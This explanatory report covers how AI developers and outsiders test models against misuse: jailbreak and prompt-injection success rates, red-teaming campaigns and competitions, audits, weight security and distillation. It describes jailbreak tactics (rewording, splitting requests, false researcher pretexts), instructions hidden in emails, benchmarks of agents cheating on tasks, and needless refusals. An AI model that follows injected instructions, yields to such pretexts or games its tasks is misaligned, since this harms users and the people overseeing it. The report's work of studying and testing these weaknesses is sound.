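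Real attempts are not independent, however, and this can work for or against the attacker. A model may always answer a few of the test requests and never answer the others. An attacker who sent one of the few it answers would succeed on the first try, but would fail with any of the others even after 200 attempts. An average score would not show this pattern. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, Haiku 5.5 would have scored 83.6 per cent, almost exactly its actual result, if it had carried out ten of the 61 malicious requests every time and refused the other 51 every time.

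Attackers also learn from each refusal. They can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts, claim to be a security researcher or build up to it slowly. An attempt after 50 refusals may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Cisco, which sells security products, found that single-prompt attacks on Claude models succeeded in a low single-digit percentage of cases, but that the rate rose to 11 to 16 per cent once attackers could adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

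Attackers also choose the wording they think is most likely to work, often after seeing what has worked for others, rather than picking requests at random from a developer's test set. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, thousands of people can use it on their first attempt, and the 0.29 per cent figure no longer applies to them. Developers have an advantage too, because they can detect repeated attempts. A company that notices 50 refused requests for malware from one account can close the account before the 51st, but the refusal tests don't measure that protection.

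Anthropic counts repeated attempts when it tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2 per cent of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 per cent of the time against Haiku 5.5. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was still 24.4 per cent when the model operated a computer through its screen. Readers would learn more about persistent misuse from a similar count for harmful requests than from an average over single attempts.

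Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts in each of 54 situations. On coding tasks, 58 per cent of its attempts succeeded against Haiku 4.5 and fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. This is a large improvement against tricks learned on older models, but a person attacking Haiku 5.5 can practise on that model directly.

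## External red-teaming and independent testing

A developer's refusal test contains only the requests that its writers thought of. Developers invite outsiders to attack their models and find requests the test missed, and some outsiders do this without being invited. A doctor or lawyer may also spot a dangerous answer that the developer's staff would mistake for a good one.

### A campaign from start to finish

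OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign, meaning a test of one model or one kind of problem. This is OpenAI's own account, so it is better evidence of what the procedure is than of how well it works.

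Staff first decide what to test by reviewing early results, past problems with the company's rules and likely uses of the model, then asking who might harm whom and how. The possible subjects go well beyond the capability thresholds and include bias in hiring and lending, self-harm, privacy, and bad medical or legal advice.

The topics a test covers determine who should do the testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people who knew about misleading images and biased portrayals. The company also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages.

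Staff then choose which version of the model the testers get. A version without safeguards can reveal risks early, but it is awkward to use and behaves differently from the product. With a nearly finished version, testers can try to get past the model's refusals and some of the filters, though monitoring and account bans may still be missing. Only the released product has all the safeguards, but the public is already using it by then.

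Time limits all the main steps that Ahmad and colleagues list, although they do not include it as one. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the US and UK government institutes that tested o1 in 2024 had only "a limited period" of access before its release.

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it gives testers open-ended instructions. For a more structured test, it specifies the topics, the kind of attacker to imitate and the format of the findings. Testers may work through the API, which lets them send many requests automatically, or through the ordinary product, which is closer to normal use. Some get a site that shows several answers side by side.

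Each tester records the request, the answer, the type of problem, a severity rating and usually the reasons for that rating. OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing rule covers the behaviour. If none does, they must write one or decide how the model should behave instead. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode, for example, found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, a problem few people would have thought to test for in advance.

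In the clearest case of prevention, testers found that some indirect descriptions got sexual images past DALL-E 2's defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

OpenAI turns the findings into automated tests so that it can retest cheaply. After testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, the company had GPT-4 write many more requests like the ones they had used. A classifier then checked whether the language model that prepares requests for DALL-E 3 refused the bad ones or rewrote them acceptably. This method shows whether a fix works against close variants of a known attack, but finding new kinds of attack requires new testers.

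Finally, OpenAI publishes some of the results in a system card. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions people tested and when, the testers' backgrounds, and examples it chooses from those that influenced its decisions.

### Five kinds of outside testing

Invited experts are one of several sources of outside scrutiny.

| Kind | Who does it | Usual access | Main limit |
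|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists whom the developer invites | Versions from before or after release | The developer chooses the people and the scope |
| Public competition | Anyone who signs up, usually for prizes | Models on the organiser's site, often unnamed | Results depend on who turns up and what tasks they get |
| Bug bounty | People paid for each valid finding | The product or a demonstration of it | It pays only for the listed kinds of failure |
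| Government institute | Government engineers and scientists, with outside specialists | Often a version from before release | Time is short and results may stay secret |
| Independent audit | An outside body that checks a company's claims | Internal records and staff as well as models | The deepest kinds are not yet feasible |

The categories overlap. In February 2025 Anthropic held a week-long public bounty challenge in which outsiders attacked a demonstration of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to block help with weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and over 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a single universal jailbreak. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned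 a total of $55,000. According to HackerOne, one team had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline universal one, and the other two used several jailbreaks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only baseline safeguards at the time, but the classifiers were a trial of stronger ones, and Anthropic's later bounties have concentrated on that stricter tier. Anthropic ran one round, largely by invitation, to stress-test its ASL-3 safeguards. The current programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), covers universal jailbreaks in released systems with ASL-3 protections. In a risk report, Anthropic likewise lists the bounty among its measures for ASL-3 models. The old ASL-2 Standard also required such a bounty, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak in a weaker model today may not be eligible for a reward.

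Anthropic's safety roadmap also includes the goal of developing automated red-teaming methods that outperform the hundreds of people in its bounty. Meeting that goal would provide evidence about the stricter safeguards, because the bounty covers those. The methods might still help with testing weaker models, since using the same software to attack another model costs little more than the computing.

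Government testers can have more access to the system than bounty hunters do. Anthropic gave the American and British institutes direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could refine an attack instead of learning only that it had failed. The company communicated with them daily during critical phases. It found that repeated rounds of testing uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation, which is a good reason to avoid very short campaigns.

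### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic acted as external testers of each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. At least three of the six (Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini) were below-threshold models. Both companies tested through the API, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models to allow the tests. The results therefore mostly reflect refusal training on its own.

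For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, producing roughly 1,200 prompts. It scored each model on the most harmful 10% of its answers, which reflects persistent misuse better than a plain average. The four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and both Claudes) generally resisted the jailbreaks, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak.

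The two Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff reviewed the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the automated grader, which often marked tactful redirections as failures because they were not blunt refusals. Without this review, OpenAI could have published a ranking that mostly reflected differences in how the models declined requests.

The staff also found the opposite kind of error: in some cases the Claude models resisted requests translated into little-used languages, apparently because they didn't understand them. A more capable model might understand the same requests and comply.

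In another test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which human red-teamers had manipulated OpenAI's own models into breaking their instructions. Both Claude models did even better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the testers had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The same bias affects any comparison that relies on recorded attacks.

Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4, trained to help without refusing, as an agent in place of human testers. The agent invented situations and played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model scored the conversations without being told which model was being tested.

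GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, including ones about drugs, bombs and planning attacks, if the system prompt encouraged them to. In most of these cases a direct request was enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more and needed more elaborate pretexts. Sonnet 4 seemed about as cautious as o3 but had high scores for needless refusal in less than 1 per cent of the conversations, compared with about 4 per cent for o3.

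OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a model card that April, and API customers could write the kind of system prompt that Anthropic used. The exercise is thus a fairly direct example of outsiders finding, only after release, a serious weakness in a model that its developer had thought too ordinary to document.

These results support only limited conclusions. Anthropic warned that its absolute scores were meaningless because they depended on 250 somewhat arbitrary starting prompts. Neither company tested the other's finished products.

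The exercise has not become routine either. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Anthropic expected such coordinated work to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio". Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the month the two companies published their findings, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms. A tester that relies on a rival for access can lose it for reasons unrelated to safety.

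### Competitions and public trackers

Competitions subject models to more persistent attacks than most company tests do. Zou, Lin and colleagues, from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, ran one in spring 2025 in which people tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules, for example by handing over data they should have protected. Towards AI reports a prize pool of $171,800 and nearly 2,000 participants. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic settings, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

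That is about one success in 30 attempts, so 100 independent attempts would have about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰). This is consistent with Towards AI's report that participants broke nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts.

Several of the models were in the baseline tier. Promptfoo's *Agent Policy Hacking* (2025) lists o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some of Google's small, cheap Flash models among those affected. In a follow-up competition, participants had the harder task of hijacking an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that all the models were vulnerable.

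Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, collects the company's reports on 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks, covering bias and harmful content as well as weapons. The company keeps the test items private. For the two weapons benchmarks, it attacks each model with jailbreaks, in single messages and longer conversations, and publishes the chance that one attempt succeeds. Another benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

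| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gray Swan has also held 19 public competitions since September 2024. It hides the models' names from participants so that they cannot focus on a particular one. In the November 2026 round, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan does not indicate which models their developers consider below dangerous-capability thresholds.

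A tally on the tracker shows that red-teaming skill varies widely. Of 4,508 red-teamers, 1,179 (about a quarter) managed at least one break, and together they made 157,308, or about 133 each. A developer that hired a few testers at random could easily get a team that found nothing.

In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers private tests with findings they can cite in a model card, which gives it a commercial reason to please them. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It is somewhat reassuring that Gray Swan named Nvidia's model as the easiest to break in the November competition, even though it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia.

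The competitions are public but not fully independent of AI developers. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the follow-up competition with staff of the two government institutes (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). Developers' involvement probably makes the tasks more realistic, and the result was not flattering, but a critic could reasonably want one such competition that no developer had helped to design.

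### Which less capable models get tested

Before release, outside testing goes mainly to the strongest models, which is why Claude Haiku 4.5 went without government tests.

The American government's scheme has the same focus. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a test took place. OpenAI's chief executive nonetheless said that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process productive.

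Outsiders therefore can't tell what standard a model had to meet, or whether a bad result would have changed anything. These questions mostly don't apply to small models, because the request covers only the most advanced ones.

Less capable models are tested after release, when anyone with an account can try, including through competitions, trackers and exercises like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing after release makes some sense for models that can do limited damage, since there aren't enough experts to examine every model in advance. But the first customers use such a model before independent testers have examined it, and a company that builds on a cheap model might not wait for a tracker to include it.

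### What a clean result proves

Sometimes the testers fail completely. How reassuring this is depends on how many attempts they made and how good they were.

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with the same unknown probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate, meaning the highest p still reasonably compatible with no successes, is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

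| Failed attempts, with no success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 300,000 | About 0.001% |

Even if the bound holds, a second attacker could still be likely to succeed. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, an attacker who made the same number of attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who considered every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely before the test would now give that attacker about an even chance.

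In a test described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts on four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity.

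No attempt produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,000 random failures imply that, on either model, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of random combinations from this toolkit would produce one. A cleverer attacker might succeed more often. On Grok 4.5, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks, while the experts' combinations produced another 385 from half as many attempts, so the success rate of random combinations can be a poor guide to what experts could achieve.

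FAR.AI acknowledges that its standard is a minimum and that meeting it does not make a model secure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the safeguards OpenAI adds for High capability, so its clean results are not evidence about baseline safeguards.

A further difficulty is that attempts may not be independent. If one person sends 1,000 variations on one idea, that is closer to one attempt than to 1,000, because they will all fail if the idea is bad. It is therefore often safer to count testers than messages. If 50 specialists each spend a week on a model and all fail, up to about 6 per cent of similar specialists might still succeed, however many messages the 50 sent. The problem is worse in automated red-teaming, where one program can send a million messages that share the same blind spot.

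A single successful attack, by contrast, proves that a weakness exists, and no statistical analysis is needed. Red-teaming is therefore much better at showing that safeguards fail than at showing that they work.

### Is it mostly for show?

In a sceptical 2024 paper, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". They reviewed industry examples and the research literature, and found that the term covered very different activities, often with a vague purpose. Testers attacked different things with different resources, and companies differed in what they disclosed and how they responded to the results. A developer could therefore announce that it had red-teamed a model without telling the public anything definite. The researchers accept that companies may use the method well internally, and apply the charge of theatre to the idea that red-teaming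 can deal with every risk.

Ahmad and colleagues, who cite this paper, largely agree. They write that red-teaming does not solve every problem and that its findings go out of date as models change. They also want outsiders to set thresholds and hold companies accountable for the risks that testers discover. A developer cannot provide either of these by running another red-teaming campaign.

The results of some campaigns are a better reply to the criticism that red-teaming is theatre. OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 after red-teaming, before releasing it. Four teams beat Anthropic's classifiers in a public test that Anthropic paid for. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks on one leading model for about $58 but found none on two others after spending more than $14,000, so the same test can distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. The criticism is strongest when a developer picks the testers, the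 scope and the examples it publishes, as in much of the invited red-teaming that model cards report.

Payment can give external testers a conflict of interest. A tester who is paid a fee and hopes for another contract has a reason to soften public criticism. Bounty programs create the opposite incentive by rewarding testers for each failure they find, but only for the types of failure the program lists. Ahmad and colleagues raise a different conflict: testers often have research or business interests of their own, and seeing a model early gives them an advantage.

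Testers can also pose a danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how roughly 50,000 outside workers used Anthropic's models without the usual blocking. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic said many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated weapon-makers. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have gained access by being hired as a red-teamer.

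This risk is smaller with a below-threshold model because an infiltrator has less to extract. Red-teaming can still harm honest testers, who may spend weeks reading abuse, some of it aimed at groups they belong to. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support.

### Legal protection and audits

A developer's monitoring software can't easily distinguish a researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests from a criminal who does the same. The developer may close the researcher's account, and a researcher who publishes the results could face a legal claim for breaking the terms of use. Unlike invited testers, independent testers often don't have permission for this work, and they are the most likely to examine small models that attract little attention.

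*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for safe harbours, rules that protect people who test in good faith. It proposes limiting the protection to testers who follow established good practice, and drafting it so that nobody escapes liability for real harm. The good-practice condition is sensible, but someone would have to define good practice without simply adopting whatever suits the developers.

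Their larger proposal is independent audits, in which outsiders would check a company's claims against confidential information. They define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, so an audit could cover a capable model below the thresholds. They want audits to cover risks that the capability thresholds leave out, including facilitation of self-harm and addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions.

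Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception. The best current audits reach the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as the starting point for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

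Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if companies had to buy audits. But the paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and work under standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

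Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A developer can change a model, its filters or its system prompt within days. Most of the tests described here have no expiry rule, so a customer who reads an earlier favorable result has to check whether the developer still sells the system that was tested.

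## Security of model weights and company systems

Red-teamers usually attack a model through the developer's product or API, where monitoring, classifiers and account bans can stop them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, where none of these protections apply. Developers try to prevent theft with information security, which covers their offices, staff, suppliers and networks as well as the weights.

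### Why protect a weaker model?

Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure it had before training), which it may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could therefore generate a million words of scam letters (about 1.3 million tokens) for less than $7.

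If the developer has correctly judged that a model is below the threshold, the model would not give a thief much help with a weapon. The thief could still use it to write scam letters, and the developer couldn't cut off access by closing an account. Developers can fix a jailbreak with an update, but they can't recall a copied file. However, a swindler can often download a free model that does the job nearly as well, so the everyday harm from one stolen model is a fairly weak reason for expensive security.

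For models below the dangerous-capability thresholds, protecting customer data is a better reason for strong security than protecting the weights. A law firm that uses a cheap model to summarise contracts would suffer far more from the theft of the contracts than from the theft of the model. OpenAI lists customer data among its critical assets, alongside weights and training data, and Anthropic says its security programme also covers customer data.

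A company will use the same offices, staff accounts and networks for its later models as for its current ones. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers such as states go undiscovered for years. An intruder who gets in while the company has only below-threshold models might still be there when it trains a dangerous one.

### The six parts of Anthropic's baseline

Anthropic required every model to meet the security half of its ASL-2 Standard until February 2026, when it dropped the standard as a requirement. The stated aim was a system that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". These attackers look for poorly guarded targets, for example by sending the same deceptive email to thousands of companies or scanning the internet for outdated software. The standard did not guarantee protection against persistent attackers who targeted Anthropic specifically.

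Anthropic divided the requirements into six parts. The last column gives the kind of trouble that each part makes less likely.

| Part | What the standard called for | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Regular reviews of vendors' and suppliers' security; frequent software updates | Break-ins through a supplier or an old software flaw |
| Offices | Visitor logs and restrictions; security keys for highly sensitive work; a view of what is on the network | Intruders who steal equipment or plug in their own |
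| Workforce | Security training for all staff; access tied to job roles; fast response to incidents | Deceptive emails, weak passwords, careless or dishonest employees |
| Compartmentalization | Separate systems; access only from approved devices; rules on copying weights | An intruder who moves from one system to the next |
| Infrastructure | Disk encryption, monitoring, procedures for lost devices, outside validation, rewards for reported flaws | Lost laptops and weaknesses that nobody has noticed |
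| Operations | Managed configurations, compliance drills, mandatory external reviews | Protections that lapse as the company grows and changes |

The security measures are meant to back each other up. Training makes employees less likely to type a password into a fake login page. If one does, the attacker still lacks the employee's security key, a small physical device that sensitive systems require, and is using a computer the company hasn't approved. If the attacker gets past both checks, the stolen account should open only the systems the employee needs for their job, and the weights should be on other systems. By then, the monitoring software has had several chances to raise an alarm.

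Office security matters even for a company whose main asset is a file, because physical attacks can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The standard's wording left Anthropic a lot of room. Anthropic had to review suppliers "regularly" and automate some checks "where possible", but the standard gave no intervals. It called for strict rules on copying weights but did not limit the number of copies or the number of people with access. The number of people is particularly contested. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or impractical.

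The security requirements were stricter than the Deployment Standard in one respect, because they required Anthropic to bring in outside reviewers. The Deployment Standard let the company judge its own refusal training and monitoring.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Sella Nevo and his colleagues, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and gives the experts' estimates of how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker. The resulting scale has five security levels, each named for the attacker it should withstand. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

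| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, external reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two independent layers of security, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
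| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four independent layers, limits built into hardware on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers, weights stored on a network with no outside connection |

The ASL-2 Security Standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2. Their stated aims are almost the same, and most of their measures match, including visitor logs, security keys, supplier reviews, disk encryption, rules on copies of the weights, and procedures for lost devices. RAND's version is stricter on storage because it keeps weights off employees' own devices, whereas Anthropic's allowed any "approved, restricted" system. This difference may matter in practice, since the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still have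 weights on their laptops, though without naming a company.

SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The ASL-2 Standard included an insider risk programme, which RAND doesn't require until SL3. But the programme only had to tie access to job roles, which does nothing about a dishonest employee whose job requires access to the weights.

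Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard comes close to RAND's SL3 but falls somewhat short of it on insiders. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that attack indiscriminately. In May 2025, when Anthropic first applied the standard, it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that models at this level did not warrant protection against them. SL3 has no such exception for disgruntled employees.

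Security measures for stronger models can also protect weaker ones, because a company can't easily build separate offices and networks for each. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, it said many of the measures were already in place. All its models were under ASL-2 at the time, so they had better protection than that standard required.

However, some ASL-3 measures protect small models less than large ones. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so that it can catch a thief before the copying is finished. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 11.6 days to copy a one-terabyte model but only about 14 hours to copy a 50-gigabyte one, so the smaller theft could be finished before the next working day.

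"Can probably stop" refers to a single operation, which is what RAND's feasibility scores describe. As with jailbreaks, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts. The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often companies at SL2 lose data. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed much more about the higher levels. RAND describes the lists as a starting point, not a complete standard, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

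Securing a model's weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level scale to techniques and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways these can leak. An employee can give away some of this knowledge in a short conversation, so a rival could learn how to build a company's next model without gaining access to the current one.

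### What other developers and the EU code promise

According to its governance framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and uses controls such as requiring several people to approve access. It screens and trains its staff, and limits how often they can query the model's parameters. It also runs models in a sandbox, an environment that restricts outside connections by default.

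OpenAI's list is in some ways stronger than Anthropic's old baseline. Anthropic introduced approval by a second person as an ASL-3 measure, while OpenAI's framework covers even models below its High threshold if they meet legal definitions based largely on training compute. But OpenAI doesn't name the attackers it expects to stop, so a reader can't place its security on RAND's scale. OpenAI also presents the measures as examples and doesn't say that all of them apply to every model.

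Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended security at about SL2 for models that reached its first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic required roughly the same security for models below its own threshold for such weapons. Google's ordinary security may have been no worse than Anthropic's, since Google has long experience of defending its networks and may do much more than the framework recommended.

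Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) promise adequate protection for each model that poses systemic risk, and for its physical infrastructure, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The standard for adequacy depends on the company's "Security Goal", in which it names the attackers it intends to withstand. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the kinds of measures that may follow: fixing vulnerabilities, preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders.

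The code exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible as far as theft is concerned, because few people would steal a model worse than one they can get for free. It also means the commitment may not apply to many small, cheap models. "Inferior" could be hard to apply, since a model that is worse overall may be better at one dangerous task. The exemption applies regardless of any customer data on the same systems, which companies must instead protect under the EU's data protection law.

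### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without breaking into the developer's systems. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to answer in the same way. The imitation is usually weaker, but making it requires only accounts and the money to pay for them.

Anthropic's original ASL-2 security commitments included protection against distillation and other large-scale attacks, but the company removed this commitment in October 2024. It said that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

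This argument holds up reasonably well for catastrophic harm. If a model can't help a novice make a weapon, an imitation of it probably can't either. It is weaker for everyday harm, because the imitator decides whether to copy the model's refusals along with its abilities, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use the copy. Distillation may also help a competitor catch up and then go further with its own training, so copying a harmless model could be a step towards building a dangerous one.

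Developers have since reported large-scale distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train its own. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic warned that models built this way were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

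Those figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A cap on each account's use, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, would have missed most of this activity unless it was very tight. To detect it, Anthropic would have had to notice that many accounts were behaving alike. Outsiders can't check the accusations, and both companies have a commercial interest in making them. The accusations don't contradict the reason Anthropic gave in 2024, because by 2026 its strongest models were no longer under ASL-2.

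### What a certificate attests

When customers ask whether a developer is secure, the developer usually shows them certificates. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. OpenAI cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, and says its programme also follows three related standards for cloud services and privacy.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report. The company describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and an independent accounting firm checks them against general criteria for security and, if the company wishes, for confidentiality, privacy and other subjects. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during that period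 and check that the company closed their accounts on time.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must show an outside assessor that it identifies its risks, assigns people to deal with them and keeps reviewing the results. ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to managing AI, and CSA STAR Level 2 is an independent assessment of cloud security.

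These certificates are decent evidence of baseline security. Opportunistic attackers rely on unclosed accounts and missing software updates, and an auditor who samples a company's records over several months has a fair chance of finding such lapses. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own controls, not whether a skilled intruder could get around them. The certificate may not cover the systems that hold the weights, and the full SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

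Penetration tests by hired experts come closer to answering that question. Both companies say they commission them, but neither publishes the results in any detail. Anthropic did disclose that auditors of its initial ASL-3 design had suggested important improvements, and that it still had work to do on "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The latter disclosure is useful because a company can have a control in place and still exempt some staff or systems from it.

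Outsiders can't check most claims about security at AI developers. They can send a model harmful requests and count the refusals, but testing a company's network without permission is a crime. Developers also have good reason to keep their defences secret, since a detailed account would help attackers. Customers therefore have to rely on security certificates, the company's own description and its record of known failures.

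### Leaks and breaches

The table lists some of the cases that have become public.

| When | Developer | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | Confidential files about its AI chips and data centres | An engineer copied them; a jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details of its AI designs from a staff discussion forum | A hacker got into its internal messaging system |
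| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of its LLaMA model | Meta had shared them with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | An employee of a customer with early access posted them |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Chat histories and secret keys, left open to anyone | DeepSeek left a database unprotected, and security researchers found it |
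| November 2025 | OpenAI | Names and email addresses of some API customers | An attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that analysed website use for OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of Claude Code, its programming tool | Anthropic included it in a public release by mistake |

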